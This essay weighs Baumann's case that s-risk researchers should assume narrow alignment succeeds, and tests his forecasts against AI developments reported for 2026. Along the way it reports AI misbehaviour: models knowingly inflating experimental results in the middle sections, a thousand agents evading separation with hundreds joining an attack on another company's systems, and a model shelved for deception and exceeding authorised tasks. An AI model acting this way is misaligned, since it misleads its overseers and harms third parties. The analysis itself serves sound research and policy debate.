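Baumann advises people focused on s-risks to assume that narrow alignment will succeed, and to work on the s-risks that would remain. They could develop surrogate goals, for example, or, if they prefer non-technical work, try to persuade people to care about suffering, since aligned AI would give more power to whatever values its operators hold. He gives this advice because an aligned AI could still cause an s-risk, and he finds it unclear whether alignment reduces expected suffering at all. A common argument holds that alignment is worth working on even if success is 80 per cent likely, because so much depends on the other 20 per cent. In *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment*, Baumann accepts this argument for people who think alignment is the most important thing about the future, but not for those focused on s-risks.

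High probability alone does not justify this advice. Suppose a year of planning for aligned AI prevents one unit of suffering if AI turns out to be aligned, and a year of planning for misaligned AI prevents *x* units if it turns out to be misaligned. At Baumann's 80 per cent probability of alignment, the expected reductions are 0.8 and 0.2*x* units, so misaligned AI is the better target if *x* is above 4. At 90 per cent the threshold is 9, and at 50 per cent it is 1.

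Baumann addresses part of this in a footnote by adding the premise that aligned and misaligned AI are not extremely different in how easy they are to influence. He finds this plausible because he cannot tell which is easier. This uncertainty doesn't show that the difference is small. But if it is evenly balanced, it favours neither plan, and the higher probability of alignment can still decide between them. Aligned AI may also be easier to influence, because its developers could choose to give it a surrogate goal, while developers of a misaligned system might fail to give it any goal reliably.

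The footnote leaves out the amount of suffering at stake, which also affects *x*. If misaligned AI would cause ten times as much suffering as aligned AI, and people could prevent the same share of it in both cases, *x* would be 10 and Baumann's advice would fail even at 90 per cent. He is unsure whether alignment reduces suffering, which suggests that he would not expect such a large difference, but he gives no estimate.

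### Is partly successful alignment the most dangerous case?

Dividing AI into aligned and misaligned may also hide the worst possibility. Baumann had written in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* that it would be "a striking coincidence" if alignment research were also the best way to reduce s-risks. A commenter replied that such coincidences are common in computer science, where the same algorithm can sort numbers or words.

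Another commenter, who had written earlier about suffering-focused AI safety, granted the point but thought that the worst failures would arise only because people had tried to align AI. An AI that had learned in detail what humans value could, through an error, pursue the opposite and bring about exactly what people find unbearable. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would have no reason to produce that outcome. On this view, the main danger is alignment that works in some respects but goes wrong overall, often called a "near miss".

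A reply, apparently Baumann's, disputed this, arguing that a completely misaligned AI could also cause suffering as a side effect or fight with aligned AIs. The reply accepted that some designs might be worse than either complete success or complete failure, but said it was not obvious that alignment work makes them more likely. Even if the first efforts did, further efforts might make them less likely. This last point matters most for someone choosing a career. Near misses might be impossible if nobody worked on alignment, but once many people do, an extra researcher may be more likely to turn a near miss into a success than a harmless failure into a near miss.

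Near misses could still change Baumann's advice. Suppose they make up 5 of the 20 percentage points he gives to failure. Preventing them would then be a better focus than aligned AI if a year of work prevented more than 16 times as much suffering, assuming in each case that the scenario it addresses occurred. That is a large factor, but some people who worry about near misses think they account for most expected suffering. The second commenter favoured research that might help in either case: work on bargaining, threats and surrogate goals, and on using AI for a few decisive tasks before anyone has fully specified human values.

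### Suffering-focused proposals in 2026

The more recent proposals put more weight on governance. In *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?*, the Center for Reducing Suffering suggests taking AI seriously without making it the only priority. AI might lock in harmful values for a very long time, and its abilities are growing quickly. But a small group of altruists may have little effect on a technology driven by such strong economic and strategic pressures, and better alignment could also make AI more useful to people with bad intentions. The Center favours building a field of suffering-focused AI governance, along with research on neglected topics such as worst-case AI safety and suffering in artificial minds.

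Suffering-focused AI governance means designing the laws, institutions and norms around AI to reduce suffering. Much of it would overlap with ordinary AI policy. For example, a government might already require developers to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. A suffering-focused adviser might ask the government to also consider how AI will affect farmed animals, or whether AI systems themselves could suffer.

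In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Leighton and Veldran (2026) distinguish human misuse of AI, uncontrolled AI with misaligned goals, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. They consider the last especially overlooked. An AI could faithfully adopt society's present values and expand factory farming, because most societies now accept it. Baumann also warned that human intentions are not always good, but he was thinking mainly of AI that still follows its operators. Leighton and Veldran add the possibility that people lose control of an AI that has accurately learned their values, and can then no longer correct the values it learned.

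They see the underlying problem as more about values than technology. They want policymakers and developers to prioritize preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect it, keep AI under responsible human control, and cooperate internationally on the basis of compassionate values. This fits Baumann's view that values matter more if alignment is likely. But their scenarios include both unemployment from automation and the spread of wild animal suffering, and they don't say how likely or how large each is. Someone deciding what to work on would still need the comparison that Baumann left out in 2017.

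Work on both approaches continues on a small scale. Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change meant to make bargaining safer without leaving any party worse off. Safe Pareto improvements are one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's two research streams. The Center for Reducing Suffering has the equivalent of about three full-time staff, according to its *Update and fundraising call* (2026), and plans to start a working group on s-risks and AI governance in January 2027. It is also trying to raise $100,000 by March to hire one or two researchers in AI or space governance.

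## Checking the essay's forecasts against AI in 2026

Baumann was sceptical about technical work on the control problem largely because he expected a soft takeoff, relatively long timelines and economy-like AI. Nine years is long enough to check some of these forecasts, but he gave no dates or probabilities, so each one first needs a criterion for judging it.

### Timelines

"Relatively long" is vague, but long timelines matter to Baumann's argument because they give others time to work on safety and make the eventual systems hard to foresee. His forecast will therefore look poor if AI surpasses people at nearly all mental work by about 2030, and good if this takes until the middle of the century.

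Most people on one large forecasting panel expect the later date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, defines general AI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039, which makes the overall chance roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events, gave a median of 2047 on the same assumption.

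However, forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress. The same panel predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The median answers were between 3 and 4 hours. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

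Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that they nearly always underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters were the furthest behind, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of over 1,000 expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

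AI progress has been fairly close to even an unusually aggressive scenario. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes a takeoff from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, put real progress on measurable predictions at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, although they expected it to come later because computing power and staff would grow more slowly.

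Todd also notes that, as he and most forecasters expected, AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Someone could therefore accept all these results and still think 2050 is about right for AI that can do every office job. But when forecasters keep missing in the same direction, it makes sense to move their dates earlier. Baumann's forecast could still come true, but it looks less likely than it did in 2017.

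### One domain after another

Baumann also expected AI to overtake people in one field at a time, which he contrasted with an intelligence explosion. Uneven abilities across fields would support this forecast, and a sudden rise in every field at once would be evidence against it.

AI abilities are uneven. In forecasting contests run by the website Metaculus, a team of AI systems trailed professional forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, too small to be statistically meaningful, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. But in METR's November tests, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable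 Tasks* (2026). The likely reason for the difference is that developers can train a model by trial and error on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, while it may take years to learn whether a research direction is good.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers more ordinary work. It contains 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly freelance jobs, ranging from architecture to audio editing. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

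| Date | Best AI agent | Projects completed to standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last score is from *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the model. The July score is from *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元 on an update to the index. Better models explain only part of the rise to July. By then, a second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for correction, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project.

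Some of the detail supports Baumann, because AI performance seems to depend more on the kind of work than on the amount. In 2025, agents did well at sound effects, logos and written reports, and badly where they had to check their own work visually, as in architecture and game design. By July, results across the whole index also showed that projects that took people longer were not consistently harder for AI, although in programming they are.

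The speed is harder to reconcile with a gradual process. Todd points out that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20. A natural way to allow for this is to use the odds of success, which rose from about 1/39 to about 7/10 in thirteen months, a 27-fold increase. Another 27-fold increase would bring the score to about 95 per cent. The trend may not continue, and the index leaves out teamwork and jobs that involve talking to clients. But if the trend did continue, Baumann would be right that abilities arrive separately, and society would still have little time to adjust.

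### Did superhuman programming bring everything else?

Another reader replied to the 2017 Forum comment that superhuman programming would quickly bring superhuman ability in everything else. This reader argued that the best programmer in the world could not write a winning chess program without understanding chess, and that an intelligence explosion would similarly require an understanding of intelligence. Because intelligence is many abilities rather than one, the reader expected several waves of progress.

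AI research is the obvious place to test the disagreement, because it is how programming skill would lead to better AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. They compared the results with a method in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published this method, and neither model had seen it. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

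Both models also repeated nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still did not match its results, so they seem to have trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out.

Owen and Bye tested only one research problem, but other results point the same way. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents worked on the questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

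These findings favour the reader who expected several waves. Models can now do much of the programming that people once found hard, but they have not so far become superhuman at everything. Anthropic credits Fable 5.2 with helping its engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. The reader who predicted superhuman ability in everything can reply that they had already allowed for hidden difficulties in software development, such as understanding many different systems well enough to write algorithms for them. If "programming" includes inventing new learning methods, AI is not yet superhuman at it and the prediction remains untested. But the prediction then amounts to little more than the claim that an AI able to do everything needed to build better AI will soon build better AI. That may be true, but it no longer gives early warning, because programming skill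 in the ordinary sense would not be a sign that the explosion was near.

### Is takeoff still likely to be soft?

AI can speed up research without being able to do it alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on interviews and internal company data. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research and found no bottleneck that would clearly stop the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

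A doubling of research speed is consistent with either kind of takeoff, because the difference depends on how much progress the next doubling needs. Suppose AI systems have to make a year's worth of progress, at the original speed, to double the speed of research. If every later doubling needs the same amount of progress, the first takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on. The whole series would fit within two years, which is an intelligence explosion. If each doubling needs twice as much progress as the last, each takes a year, and people have time to respond.

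Human work could also limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 90 per cent of research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go at most ten times faster. Owen and Bye's results suggest that people still contribute something important. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. Others doubt that even full automation of AI research would transform the economy. METR (2025) began studying this disagreement with a small survey of forecasters. Baumann's soft takeoff is still possible, but it now depends on research problems getting harder fast enough, or on people remaining necessary.

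### Agents in large groups

AI in 2026 is partly economy-like, since developers often run many agents together, splitting a job among them or having one check another's work. The reviewing agent in the Remote Labor Index is a simple example.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind considered a much larger version in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argue that general intelligence might first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, none of which is generally intelligent alone. Testing each agent separately could miss abilities that only the group has. They propose keeping such groups in controlled markets, with records of transactions, reputations for individual agents and human oversight. Such a group is close to what Baumann meant by economy-like AI, but the idea that general AI could arise this way is a hypothesis. Large groups also do not always do better. In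 the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 forecasting systems did considerably worse against the professionals than a team of the best ten.

Baumann's claim that the control problem does not apply in its usual form without a unified agent now looks doubtful. During a test in summer 2026, over a thousand agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds joined an attack on another company's systems, as METR's investigators found that August. No single agent was in charge, but the developer still had a control problem, both with individual agents and with what they did together. Baumann also told Wei Dai that a fault in one of many systems would leave people time to react. This is less reassuring if the systems are copies of one model, because they may all have the same fault.

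His comparison with industrialisation has weakened for a different reason. Thousands of workshops and inventors drove industrialisation, while a few companies build the strongest AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to Todd, and AI companies use more powerful models internally than the ones they sell. Tomasik thought it more useful to ask whether a few developers or society at large would decide how AI turns out. A few developers now decide much of how the models work, although millions of people decide how to use them. Someone who wants to influence the design therefore has only a few developers to approach.

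Baumann's distinction is still useful for asking whether a danger comes from one system's goals or from the way many systems interact. But it is a poor guide to whether technical work is worthwhile, because groups of agents can create both dangers at once.

### How much safety work others are doing

Baumann forecast that AI safety work would grow to the scale of work on climate change. He limited this forecast to scenarios in which timelines are long, takeoff is soft or AI is like the economy. A low level of safety work today therefore does not refute it, because the growth may still be to come or the conditions may not hold.

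Spending on AI safety is low. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical safety, up from about 400 in total in 2022. Even if each of them cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $550 million, or roughly 0.5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue. By comparison, the world spends over a trillion dollars a year on climate measures, although most of this pays for things like solar farms and electric vehicles, which have other uses. McAleese's count will be out of date, and it probably misses many engineers who make ordinary products more reliable.

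His estimates imply growth of about 40 per cent a year. At that rate, the field would reach 100,000 people in about 2038, which would be soon enough if general AI arrived in 2050 but far too late if it arrived in 2029.

Baumann thought customers, regulation or an "AI Sputnik moment" would force companies to make AI safe. The best evidence for commercial pressure is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported in September 2026. OpenAI's head of safety said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the reported problems included deception and exceeding its authorised tasks. Customers would have reason to avoid such a product. The case shows that a leading company will sometimes give up a planned release over alignment, but customers may not have forced the decision, since OpenAI may also have been worried about lawsuits or its reputation.

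Anthropic's training delay fits Baumann's prediction less well. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company would start training its next model at least six weeks late to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this, and no law required it. The delay may also have little effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

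Regulation has been slower. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals that would create a federal AI regulator and let the government block dangerous models, the news site Transformer reported in "The strongest AI bills yet". None is law. The government has already intervened in other ways. Gangwar (2026) mentions in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that government directives led to the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos models. But according to the Chinese report on the Remote Labor Index, export controls interrupted Fable 5's evaluation, and such controls can keep a model from foreigners without making it any safer.

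The incidents of 2026 are the nearest thing so far to a Sputnik moment. They alarmed people, and a lawsuit, company pauses and bills followed. Congress created NASA less than ten months after Sputnik, but Sputnik also led the United States to build rockets faster. A government alarmed by another country's AI might likewise build AI faster, spending money on capability instead of safety.

### The three questions in 2026

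The control problem looks more central than Baumann's forecast implied. Takeoff may be faster, advanced AI consists largely of agents, and some of those agents have acted against their developers' intentions. Someone who shares Baumann's confidence in narrow alignment can point out that OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before release and brought out a later model in November, which is the kind of testing and repair he expected. A more worried observer would reply that this works only while testers can recognise a fault, and that models in Owen and Bye's experiment knowingly inflated their results. Researchers had to check every claim by hand. The two would probably disagree less about what happened in 2026 than about whether the same checks will work on much more capable systems.

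Others are doing far more technical work than in 2017, but far less than Baumann thought possible. This weakens the case for technical work less than he expected in a soft takeoff, but more than Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected in a hard one. The earlier numerical example had others doing 10 units of technical work in a hard takeoff and 1,000 in a soft one. With the other numbers unchanged and a certain fit, non-technical work is the better choice once others do more than about 27 units in a hard takeoff. Hundreds of technical researchers are already at work however fast takeoff turns out to be, so the amounts in the two cases may now be closer. Much also depends on what they work on, since a hundred people improving the reliability of commercial agents do little for someone concerned about extortion between AIs or suffering in simulated minds.

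The form of advanced AI is much easier to foresee if it arrives soon. In 2017, Baumann asked whether AI would have a utility function or a reward module, and whether it would be clean or messy. The leading systems of 2026 are messy. They are large neural networks that learn from text and then from rewards. If general AI arrives before 2030, it will probably be developed from these systems, so researchers can already run experiments on similar systems. If it arrives in 2050, today's researchers may be no better able to foresee its form than Baumann was. A new learning method could also make their work obsolete before then, and AI systems that speed up research make such a discovery more likely.

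Expecting general AI by 2029 therefore makes the case for technical work stronger than Baumann allowed in 2017, but a reader who expects it in 2050 can still accept most of his reasoning. Short timelines leave room for policy work but make its timing critical. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, one of the three proposals in Congress, would take effect 18 months after it became law. If that happened in mid-2027, they would start at the end of 2028, within the period that Lifland and Kokotajlo's simple extrapolation gives for a takeoff.
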